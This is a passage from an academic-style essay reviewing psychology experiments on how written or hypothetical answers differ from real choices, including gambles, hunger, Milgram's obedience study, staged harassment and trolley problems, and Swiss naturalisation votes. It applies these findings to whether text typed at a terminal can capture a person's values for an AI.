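Someone who cares only about average points should prefer the sure 3 only if the chance of winning 4 is below 75%. So the readers who took the 3 acted as if the chance of getting nothing was above 25%, when it was 20%. A dislike of risk could also lead to that choice. Prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes such behaviour as giving too much weight to small probabilities. The students who drew samples acted as if they gave the zero less weight than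 the readers did. Since the two options are worth nearly the same, a modest change in this weight can reverse a person's choice, so the difference of 52 percentage points may exaggerate how differently the two groups treated the zero.

Samplers were more willing than readers to take gambles with a rare bad outcome and less willing to take gambles with a rare good one, as we'd expect if they gave rare outcomes less weight. For example, 48% of readers but only 20% of samplers chose a 10% chance of 32 points over a sure 3, and 72% of readers but only 44% of samplers chose an 80% chance of losing 4 points over a sure loss of 3. Across the six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

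### How large the gap is

Later studies found a smaller difference on average. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and measured the gap in two ways. The groups differed by 9.7 percentage points in how often they chose as though the rarest outcome had little weight, and by 13.4 points in how well prospect theory, with settings taken from described gambles, predicted their choices.

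The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, but about 7.5 when both options were risky. One likely reason is that two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, and the effects may cancel out. In choices with a sure amount, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It shrank as people worked through more problems. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the size of the gap.

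The pattern also appears in studies where each draw was a real choice with a payoff. For these studies, a later review, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, gives a gap of 22.7 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and 7.9 points when they chose between two gambles. The review lists similar gaps in consumer choice, medical decisions and games against other people. However, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people neglected a rare outcome less when it was also extreme. That may limit how far the results apply to decisions about disasters, where the rare outcome is usually the worst.

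A choice between a gamble and a sure amount is also the standard way to measure someone's attitude to risk. If the designers of a terminal proposal wanted to know how much risk a person would accept, they would probably offer this kind of choice, where the answer depends most on how the person learned the odds.

### The zeros that people never drew

People who draw samples tend to stop early. The median student in Haifa made 15 draws for each problem, or about seven from each button. Seven draws from the gamble on 4 points will contain no zero about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Someone with that sample has seen one button always pay 4 and the other always pay 3, so the choice looks easy. If the seven draws contain one zero, they average 3.4 points, which is still more than 3. With two zeros, the average falls to 2.9 and the sure amount looks better.

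A person could therefore choose by comparing the averages of their draws, without thinking about probabilities. Wulff and colleagues call this the natural-mean heuristic. Samplers who had seen every possible outcome chose the option whose draws had the higher average in 66% of cases, while readers chose the option with the higher expected value in 55%. This difference makes it plausible that people use different rules to decide from draws and from stated odds, but it doesn't prove that samplers used the heuristic, since other rules can lead to the same choices.

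People who draw small samples also tend to see rare outcomes less often than the odds imply. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source that produces an outcome 10% of the time. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that 285 of them will see it exactly twice, the correct proportion. Another 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never. In their experiment, 24 of the 25 students who sampled the gamble on 4 points drew the zero less often than its odds implied. Most of those offered the 10% chance of 32 points never saw a 32. In the larger collection that Wulff and colleagues analysed, people who could stop when they liked missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

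According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains the gap. If they are right, the gap is weak evidence for the third premise, because the samplers were mistaken about the odds, which the readers knew. A defender of the terminal could say that a favourable environment is partly meant to give people correct information.

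To remove the sampling error, some researchers had people draw 100 times. Others had them draw without replacement from a set that contained the outcomes in exactly the right proportions, or gave readers a description of one sampler's draws instead of the true odds. In the studies of this kind that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, the remaining gap averaged 14.8 points. That is larger than the overall average of 9.7, but most of them used a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the usual 20 points for such choices.

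The results vary widely, from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and the methods have side effects. If a sampler never saw the 32, the matching description gives a reader a choice between a certain 0 and a certain 3. The sampler and the reader will both take the 3, whatever their attitude to risk, so we learn little from their agreement. Making someone draw 100 times means they no longer decide when to stop.

Wulff and colleagues avoided these difficulties by searching the existing data for trials in which people happened to draw outcomes in nearly the right proportions. They found 3,681, about 9% of the total. Six choice problems had enough of these trials to examine separately, and in five of them the people who sampled outcomes still gave rare ones less weight than the people who read descriptions did.

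Researchers agree less about what causes the remaining gap. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, which suggests that recent outcomes counted for more. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws. But Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people decided for themselves when to stop, so it may come from stopping at a convenient moment rather than from forgetting. Direct estimates of the weights differ even in direction. Of the analyses Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 indicated that samplers give rare outcomes too little weight and 14 indicated that they give them too much.

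Sampling error is thus the main cause of the gap, but probably not the only one. The rest of the gap gives the third premise some support, because two people with nearly the same information can still choose differently depending on how they got it. But this doesn't mean the readers' choices left out a value. Someone who reads "3 for certain" may be attracted by the word "certain", while someone who draws samples may just be comparing averages. Neither way of choosing obviously reflects the person's real attitude to risk.

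### Hungry, aroused or craving

The economist and psychologist George Loewenstein proposed a different reason why people misjudge what they will choose. He argued that states such as hunger, fear, pain and sexual arousal change what people want, and that people in one state have trouble imagining another. This is usually called the hot-cold empathy gap, where a calm or well-fed person is "cold" and an aroused or hungry one is "hot". For example, a guest who has just eaten a huge dinner may say he will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual.

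In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested this on 200 employees in Amsterdam who didn't know they were in an experiment. The employees chose a free snack to receive at work a week later, either an apple or a banana, or something unhealthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Half chose just after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Within each half, some were due to receive the snack after lunch and others late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50.

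People who chose snacks for the following week while hungry picked more unhealthy ones than people who had just eaten, even though their present hunger was irrelevant to the choice. People also took some account of how hungry they would be when the snack came.

When the week was up, the experimenters returned and let everyone choose again. People now picked far more unhealthy snacks than they had in advance. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this for all four groups, including the two whose hunger should have been the same on both days. Their explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In the formula they use, the present value of a series of benefits is

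*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …)

where *u*₀ is the benefit now, *δ* is an ordinary discount for each period of delay, and *β*, a number no greater than 1, reduces everything that isn't immediate. Suppose a chocolate bar gives a benefit of 100 when eaten and 100 in the next period, while an apple gives 25 and then 200. With *β* = 0.5 and no other discount, the two snacks compare as follows.

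| When the person chooses | Apple | Chocolate bar |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of eating | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
| One period ahead | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The person plans to eat the apple but then eats the chocolate, though neither snack has changed. Someone who writes at a terminal about how they want to live is always choosing in advance, so their text will tend to reflect what they plan to do more than what they end up doing.

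This experiment benefits from having ordinary people choose real food where they worked, but it used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger. People are also more tired late in the afternoon, which could affect what they want to eat. Still, the result is consistent with related work. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) describes an earlier study in which hungry people expected to be more interested in a plate of spaghetti for breakfast than people who had eaten did.

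Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment compared the answers of male students at Berkeley when they were calm and when they were sexually aroused. They recruited 35 men, of whom 24 answered in both states. Each man answered on a laptop by moving a marker along a scale from "no" (0) through "possibly" (50) to "yes" (100). In the aroused condition he masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while he rated his arousal at 75 out of 100 or higher.

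On 19 of the 20 questions about what the men found attractive, the average answer was higher when they were aroused. For example, the average rose from 53 to 77 on whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated, and from 41 to 69 on whether just kissing is frustrating. Aroused men also said they were more willing to have unsafe sex and to behave in morally questionable ways to get sex.

Twelve of the men answered when calm, then when aroused, and then when calm again at least a day later. Their two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly, so having answered while aroused didn't noticeably change what they said once calm. With only 12 men, though, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

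These results are stronger evidence that preferences depend on bodily state than that people mispredict their preferences. A calm man who gives a low answer about kissing may be correctly reporting how he feels at the time. He makes a prediction only when a question asks what he would do, such as whether he would falsely tell a woman he loved her to sleep with her. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Love on the Brain*, a later experiment with men and women, again found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original study. Its participants' reports of their own arousal didn't match the physiological measurements.

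Ariely and Loewenstein describe a 2002 study by Giordano and colleagues that avoids the ambiguity about prediction, because participants valued a fixed future event. The participants were heroin users receiving maintenance doses of an opioid. Those who had just had their dose, and so weren't craving, put about half as much value on getting an extra dose a week later as those who answered before their dose. Both groups were valuing a dose equally far in the future, so how they felt when they answered seems to have affected their judgement about a different day.

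Many people would trust the calmer answer about heroin, whether or not it should count for more. But cold judgements aren't always wise. Ariely and Loewenstein also cite a study in which people imagined being lost without food or water. Those about to exercise expected thirst to bother them less than those who had just exercised did. A comfortable person writing a utility function could likewise underestimate thirst and give too little weight to relieving it.

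### Feedback, bodily state and consequences

A text-only setting can remove several influences on a person's choices at once. Someone who only reads about outcomes doesn't learn from feedback, a quiet room keeps them out of some bodily states, and nothing they type there has real consequences for them. The experiments are useful because each comparison changes mainly one of these influences.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed much the same |
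|---|---|---|
| Hertwig and colleagues: readers and samplers | Learning by feedback | Computer screen, payment, underlying odds |
| Ariely and Loewenstein: calm and aroused men | Bodily state | Laptop, questions, lack of consequences |
| Read and van Leeuwen: hungry and full people choosing for the same time next week | Bodily state | Snacks on offer, length of the delay |
| Read and van Leeuwen: the same people choosing in advance and on the spot | How soon the consequence would arrive | Snacks on offer, and hunger in two of the four groups |

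None of these comparisons isolates the effect of consequences being real rather than imaginary. The employees in Amsterdam expected to eat the snack they chose in advance, so that choice also had a real consequence, only later. The closest evidence is that payment made no detectable difference to the description-experience gap. But payments in such studies are usually small, so they don't show how well hypothetical answers predict what people do when much is at stake.

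The table also shows a limit on what we can learn about terminals from the gambling experiments. The samplers used a screen too, so the gap is between description and experience, and a screen can provide either, even in plain text. *Centaur* (2024), a paper on a computer model of human behaviour, includes written versions of 79 experiments on decisions from experience. In its example, a person presses a key seven times and reads the points drawn after each press, getting 4 six times and 0 once. A designer worried about the gap could let the person in the closed room draw outcomes like this instead of reading the odds. In the question-answer counterfactual interval, where the user receives a single file, the file could at least list a long series of outcomes, though the user wouldn't decide when to stop drawing.

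This remedy works best when the outcome is a number. Reading "4 points" gives a player nearly the whole experience of winning 4 points. Reading "no side effects" a thousand times might give a parent a better sense of how rare a seizure is, but reading "seizure" wouldn't show them what the doctor would have seen.

A designer can also partly control bodily states. A real person in a closed room still gets hungry, so the designer could ask the same question before and after lunch. Ariely and Loewenstein's participants answered questions on a laptop while highly aroused, which shows that people can report what they want in that state through a keyboard. But feeding the person at different times wouldn't reproduce the last result from Amsterdam, where people changed their choices when they could have the snack at once, because there is no snack in a text-only setting.

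## Moral and social decisions on paper and in person

Gambles and snacks affect only the person choosing, but many of the habits that matter to the objection, such as taking the smallest piece at a shared table, involve other people. In 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began a series of experiments on obedience. He also described the procedure to people who weren't taking part and asked them to predict what would happen. Much like someone at a terminal, they had to predict from a description alone how people would treat one another in a room.

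### Predicting obedience

Milgram (1963) told each participant that he was helping with a study of learning. His job was to give electric shocks to another volunteer, using a machine with 30 switches labeled from 15 to 450 volts and from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The other volunteer was an actor and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue.

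Psychiatrists who read Milgram's procedure estimated that about one participant in a thousand would continue to 450 volts. Yale psychology students predicted 1.2%, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts. The Open University gives the average stopping point as 368 volts, whereas members of the public had expected about 140.

The 65% comes from one version of the experiment. Milgram ran 23, and obedience varied so widely between them that the forecasters couldn't have got every version right just by knowing that people tend to obey. Critics have also questioned what the participants believed. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes Mixon's view that obedient participants trusted the experimenter. When one man stopped at 255 volts, the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue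 damage. The man, an electrical engineer, still refused to go on. But an assurance that seems unconvincing on paper may have persuaded participants who knew less about electricity, because it came from a calm man who seemed to know the machine. If so, the forecasters and the participants disagreed about the facts, and the gap between them is weak evidence about their values.

Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archived recordings for her book *Behind the Shock Machine*, argued that many participants suspected the shocks were fake. A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books called her book "decidedly revisionist" and pointed out that Milgram's findings have held up across cultures and generations. These replications make it unlikely that the result was a fluke, but a replication that uses Milgram's staging also reproduces whatever made his participants suspicious.

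If every participant believed the shocks were real, the forecasts were badly wrong about behaviour, but they might still be right about values. Milgram, quoted by Blass, thought many participants felt that they ought to stop but were "unable to translate this conviction into action". Someone who types "I would refuse" at a terminal may be predicting his behaviour poorly but stating accurately what he cares about.

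### Imagined and real confrontations

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview with a 32-year-old man. He asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether it is important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they thought they would react, not how they thought they should.

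Woodzicka and LaFrance also advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who applied. A man in his early thirties asked 25 of them the same three questions, mixed in with ordinary ones. The other 25 heard questions that were about as surprising but not harassing, such as whether people found the applicant morbid.

| Reaction to the harassing questions | Imagined (197 women) | Real (25 women) |
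|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported the man to a supervisor | 6% | 0% |
| Politely challenged a question | 62% | 40% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

Even the 40% in the fourth row overstates how often the applicants confronted the interviewer. Most of that 40% asked why he had wanted to know, and 80% of those who asked waited until the end, when he invited questions.

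The figures for fear are not strictly comparable. The women who imagined the interview wrote down how they would feel, while the applicants rated themselves on a list of moods, which makes it easier to admit to slight fear. But a list wouldn't explain why the applicants reported less anger. They were also more afraid than the women who heard the surprising questions. Among the harassed applicants, those who felt more afraid were less likely to challenge the man (a correlation of −0.40, though from only 25 women). How angry the harassed applicants felt had almost no relation to what they did.

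Part of the explanation is probably that the written answers show what the women valued and that fear kept the applicants from acting on it. But the applicants also wanted the job, while the women who imagined the interview had no job to lose. An applicant who answers an insulting question politely may be weighing her dignity against her income, both of which she values.

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, studied a reaction that would have required much less sacrifice. At York University in Toronto, participants heard a white person make a racist comment about a black person who had just left the room. The comments ranged from moderately offensive remarks to an extreme slur. When participants then chose one of the two as a partner for an experiment, 63% chose the white person, according to HealthDay.

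People who only imagined the scene expected to be very upset and to take action. Those who were there reacted much more mildly, Kawakami told YFile, the university's news service. Fear of a confrontation is a less convincing explanation here than in the job interviews. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* notes that nobody asked the participants to confront the speaker, and they could have shown their disapproval just by picking the other partner. A digest from the British Psychological Society suggests that people predict their behaviour from their conscious attitudes, while attitudes they aren't aware of influence what they do. If that is right, the written answers left out a prejudice that few people would want an AI to preserve.

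### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, had people choose between money and another person's pain. In Cambridge, each of 20 participants met a second volunteer, felt a mild sample shock in the chair where that volunteer would sit, and received £20. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken a shock to the volunteer, and the full £1 cancelled it. After each choice, the participant watched the volunteer's hand react on video. At the end, participants could keep whatever they hadn't spent, multiplied by up to ten. The volunteer was working with the experimenters, who had filmed real shocks earlier.

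Another 26 people read a short description of the task and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while people in the real version kept £12.52. Everyone in the real version kept some money, but only 7% of the readers said they would.

The question differed slightly between the two versions, though. In the written version, people were asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of their answers are almost exactly what they would be if 2 of the 26 readers had kept everything and the other 24 had kept nothing. In the real version, people could compromise in each of 20 rounds. Someone who would never trade another person's safety for £20 might still hold back 60p a round, so the form of the question may account for some of the gap.

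FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three richer versions in which the money and the shocks were still imaginary.

- 63 people read a fuller description.
- 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer.
- 15 people also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock.

People kept more money at each step, and the last group kept about as much as those who played for real. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results suggest that real money and real pain mattered less than the other things missing from the short description.

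The last step is surprising, since one might expect people to be kinder to someone they have met. Feeling the sample shock may have reassured them. Participants in the real version rated it only 3.25 out of 10 for pain, and someone who reads the words "painful electric shocks" may imagine something much worse. If so, the readers paid to prevent a worse pain than the shocks would cause, and the people in the laboratory better understood what they were choosing.

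The fuller description, though still only text, also moved people's answers closer to what others did for real. This supports defenders of the terminal, who can say that designers should write more detailed descriptions. But the people who worked through the rounds kept more, and those who met the volunteer kept more still. These experiments don't show whether a description of any length could have the same effect as the chair and the sample shock.

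### Trolley problems with mice and volunteers

In the Milgram and Cambridge experiments, people had only bad or selfish reasons to cause pain, but in a trolley problem there is a good reason. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people who read this approve of pulling the lever. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, and most people disapprove of pushing him.

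Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the trolley problem with mice at Ghent University. A student entered a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The experimenter had already said that the study wasn't about obedience and that students could do as they thought best. When the 20 seconds ran out, no mouse received a shock.

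Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% left the button alone. Among 83 students from the same pool who only read about the situation, 34% said they would leave it alone. The real choice thus made students more willing to shock a mouse, which resembles the result from Cambridge, but the motives differed. Students who pressed the button did so to reduce the number of mice in pain, whereas the participants in Cambridge accepted more pain for money.

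The students had also rated how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice one for many in ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the mice, but did not clearly predict what students did in front of the cages. Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that the data were too weak to show that the ratings predicted hypothetical choices better than real ones. They agreed that people on average chose differently when the consequences were real.

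Another Ghent result suggests that written answers can reflect things that don't influence real choices. In the written dilemmas, students who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy approved more of sacrificing one to save many, as earlier researchers had found, but their scores had no meaningful relation to what they did with the mice. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets suggest that the written dilemmas may partly measure how vividly someone imagines a situation they have never been in. A model that learned a person's values from such answers might represent someone with a weak imagination as unconcerned about killing.

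Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, compared text and virtual reality versions of trolley dilemmas. According to Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, both found that people more often sacrificed one person to save several in virtual reality than in text. The result with mice was in the same direction, which makes it more plausible that behaviour in virtual reality is closer to real behaviour. But people wearing a headset know that nobody will die, so these studies test the effect of seeing and acting more than the effect of real consequences.

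Later experiments used human volunteers and real shocks. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reports on 438 participants, and an expanded version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered written dilemmas. Two weeks later, each faced three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

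The written answers predicted these choices to some extent. The expanded paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn calls it "very modest" in his account for general readers. Neither how close participants stood to the volunteers nor the volunteers' sex made a significant difference.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three volunteers, and about a third switched. Many of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, since some volunteers had now suffered and others hadn't. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision did not predict the second.

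Participants gave other reasons that rarely come up in discussions of trolley problems. One felt that the single volunteer was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the other two had each other. Another thought that fate had decided who sat where and didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

These reasons are more likely than obedience or fear to be values missing from a written record. On reflection, people may well want to keep a concern for evening out suffering. Readers can't express that concern in a dilemma that mentions only a choice between two people and one. A longer dilemma could describe the earlier shocks, but its designer would have to know in advance that the history mattered. The researchers learned how much it mattered by having people choose twice.

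Written answers may predict choices better when the harm is only financial. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered written trolley problems online four to five years earlier. This time, they decided which track a trolley would take, destroying the $1 bonuses of other participants on that track. Their old answers predicted their new choices to a statistically significant degree. However, both tasks took place on a screen, and participants did not have to look at the people who lost money.

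### Why no single correction works

If written answers were always wrong in the same direction, a designer could correct for the error. Based on the experiments with shocks, the designer might assume that people are more willing to hurt someone than they say. That would bring the written answers closer to what people did in Milgram's experiments, in the Cambridge experiment and in the Ghent experiment with mice.

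But the same adjustment would make the predictions worse for the job interviews. Women who imagined the interview expected to refuse to answer, walk out or tell the man off, but the actual applicants smiled and answered. The applicants were less willing to be unpleasant to the person in front of them than the women answering in writing had predicted. The Toronto participants also treated the speaker more gently than the forecasters expected.

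A designer who instead assumed that people do less to protect others than they claim would be wrong about the mouse experiment. There, students in the laboratory spared the larger group more often than people who only read about the choice said they would. The assumption fits the money experiment and perhaps the one on racism.

Even within one experiment, the size of the correction depends on how the designer presents the question. In the Cambridge experiment, the correction would be about £11 for the short description, less for the fuller one, and almost nothing for the version in which people met the volunteer. In the Ghent experiment with human volunteers, the correction would also depend on who had already received a shock.

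Common sense is also a poor guide to the right adjustment. FeldmanHall and colleagues described the money task to 88 people and asked whether participants would do more or less harm if the stakes were real. Most (74%) expected real participants to do less harm and keep less money, the opposite of what happened. Researchers would have to stage each new kind of decision and see what people do to find the right correction, which is the work a text-only setting is supposed to save.

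### Emotion, disbelief and the wish to look good

Missing detail explains part of the Cambridge result, but researchers have also proposed that people answer differently on paper because text doesn't arouse the emotions that drive real choices, a social version of the hot-cold empathy gap. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), a brain-imaging study, found that real moral decisions came with activity in the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, areas involved in emotion and social behaviour, while hypothetical decisions mainly engaged a network involved in imagination. This difference in brain activity doesn't show that the missing emotion changes what people choose. The applicants' fear is better evidence of that effect, because it was related to what they did.

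A lack of emotion doesn't explain all the results, however. In Toronto, people who imagined the racist remark expected to be more distressed than those who heard it were. In the mouse experiment, fewer students left the button alone when they saw a live mouse. This goes against an influential theory that people refuse to sacrifice one for many because they react emotionally to causing harm. Under that theory, more students should have left the button alone. It seems that written scenes can produce too little emotion, too much, or the wrong kind.

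In the staged versions, people's behaviour may be a worse guide to their values than what they write if they suspect that nobody is really suffering. Students in Ghent were on average 55% sure that the mice would get no shock. However likely the shock is, the choice is still between putting five mice at risk and putting one at risk, but doubt could make students less reluctant to press the button. Only 12 students were certain that the shock was fake, and the results were similar without the sceptics.

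Doubt matters more in the Cambridge experiment, where the money was certain but the pain might have been fake. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who had serious doubts. Of the 20 who remained, the 15 who believed most firmly in the shocks still kept £11.75 on average. Disbelief is least likely to explain the job interview results, since the applicants thought they were applying for a job and didn't know a hidden camera was filming them. They also behaved very differently from the women who imagined the interview, so disbelief can't be the general explanation for such differences.

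People may also write what makes them look good. Bostyn told Medical Xpress (2018) that in a hypothetical case people can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the consequences. He had noticed that students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards. Kawakami and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their forecasters and replied that the forecasters had been promised anonymity (Bryn, 2009). But people also like to think well of themselves, even when no one else will know their answers. Participants may also do what they think the experimenter wants, in staged choices as well as written ones.

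Someone alone at a terminal has no audience in the room, but if they know that an AI will act on what they type, they have a strong reason to describe the person they would like to be. This distorts the record when somebody else is interpreting their behaviour. It may help when they are working out what is good, since a definition of the good should probably include the courage to walk out of the interview, even if the person writing it would have stayed. But wanting to look good won't help them include considerations that haven't occurred to them. They might write at length about whether one person should suffer to spare two, and never mention that it matters who was hurt last time.

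## How well written and laboratory answers predict conduct

The staged insults and electric shocks may make written answers look less reliable than they are, because researchers didn't choose those situations at random. Researchers who stage a fake job interview probably already suspect that people will behave differently from how they expect to. Most statements about future conduct are more ordinary, such as when someone types "milk" on a shopping list and then buys it. If the failures were a few odd cases that researchers had looked for, the objection's third premise, that a text-only setting doesn't trigger some of the heuristics people use, would matter much less.

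### Sampling situations as carefully as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained of a double standard in his field. Researchers worried about whether their participants resembled people in general, but they tested them in one or two invented situations and drew conclusions about situations of every kind. According to Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998), Brunswik wanted researchers to generalise only to the circumstances or objects they had sampled.

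*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes two ways to carry out Brunswik's method, which he called representative design. A researcher can draw situations at random from people's surroundings, or build artificial ones that preserve the properties of those surroundings. Brunswik proposed the method because he thought people's ways of thinking are adapted to their environment. For example, someone using the take-the-best rule can judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants by checking which has a major-league soccer team, because cities with a team are usually larger. If a researcher invented cities and assigned the teams by tossing a coin, the same rule would make the same person look foolish.

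In a 1944 study that Hoffrage and Hertwig describe, Brunswik had someone interrupt a psychology student as she went about her day, on the street, on campus and indoors. Each time, she said which length in view was most conspicuous to her. Brunswik conceded that these situations might not represent life perfectly, but he thought they represented it better than any laboratory design could. Like a terminal proposal, his study had one participant, but it observed her in many situations instead of one.

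Hammond's rule seems too strict, because followed to the letter it would allow conclusions from a closed room only about closed rooms. An optician tests eyes with a letter chart in a dim room, and the glasses still work in the street because the same defect blurs both the letters and the road signs. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (Hogarth, 2005) describes Brunswik's demands as a high methodological standard, and few experiments meet it fully. A designer could use a weaker rule and generalise from the terminal to any situation in which the person would decide in the same way, but it is hard to know which situations those are.

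### Guessing what the experimenter wants

An experiment is a social situation with its own rules. The psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter hopes to find. In one of his demonstrations, people spent hours doing pages of sums, tearing up each finished page as instructed before starting the next. Elsewhere they would probably have questioned the task, but they assumed it had a purpose because it was part of an experiment.

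Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, argue that economists usually give participants a script that describes who they are, what they can do and what it will earn them. Psychologists often leave participants to guess these details, so two people can interpret the same task differently without anyone noticing. A person at a terminal has a similar problem if nobody has explained whether to answer as a voter, a judge or a private individual.

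The wording of a task can also change how people reason. Hertwig and Ortmann discuss the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards marked T, J, 4 and 8. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a T on one side has a 4 on the other. Only about 10% of people give the right answer, which is the T and the 8.

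In another version, people imagined being a police officer checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The logic was the same, but 74% correctly checked the beer drinker and the person who was too young. A third version used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Of the people who took the employee's side, 75% looked for someone who had worked the weekend without getting the day off. Of those who took the employer's side, 61% looked for someone who had taken the day off without working the weekend.

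All of these were word problems, so text alone was enough to bring out a way of reasoning that the letters and numbers had not. This is good evidence against any version of the third premise that rules out text as such. But people's answers also depended on whose side the text had put them on, which gives the designers of a terminal an uncomfortable amount of influence.

### Swiss voters and their prejudices

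Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to check how well people's survey answers match their decisions.

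In 2014, they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Each person judged invented applicants on ten screens. The applicants differed in seven respects, including country of origin, education and command of German, and these closely matched the information on the leaflets. Some people read a short paragraph about each applicant, called a vignette, while others saw the same facts in a table resembling a CV, called a conjoint. People saw applicants either singly or in pairs. The main comparison used only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

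In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other characteristic mattered nearly as much. The table shows how far each survey format's estimates were from the real effects of 21 characteristics.

| Survey format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) | People who accepted every applicant |
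|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Paragraph, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Paragraph, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Table, must choose one of two | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| Same as above, university students and staff | 7 | 28 | not possible |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though ten years had passed and people had a reason to hide their prejudice from a researcher. In the Toronto experiment on racism, by contrast, people's predictions gave little sign of how they would behave. One likely reason is that the Swiss respondents didn't have to predict or describe their own attitudes. They were specimens, in the terms used earlier, who judged one applicant after another and showed their prejudice in the pattern of their choices. Many of them might never have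 mentioned Turkey if they had been deliberators, writing down what makes a good citizen.

The single paragraph was the format most like the leaflet, yet responses to it showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid less attention to it. Those who saw applicants in pairs spent about 60% more time on the task, and fewer of them accepted every applicant. Getting people to take a written task seriously may therefore help more than making it look like the real decision.

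In the real decision, voters also read about a stranger and marked a ballot paper, without the applicant present. So the survey was a good test of whether answers change when they have no consequences, but not of whether they change when no other people are present. It can't show how the same voters would treat a Turkish neighbour at their door.

Even the best format was wrong about how often people reject applicants. It implied a rejection rate of about 21%, when the real rate was 37%. The analysis treats the chance of rejection as a sum,

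*r* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is 1 if the applicant has a certain characteristic and 0 otherwise, each *b* is the effect of that characteristic, and *a* is the starting level. The survey estimated the *b*s well and the overall level badly. An AI that learned from it could predict fairly well which of two applicants the voters would prefer, but it would admit too many people.

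### When imaginary money is good enough

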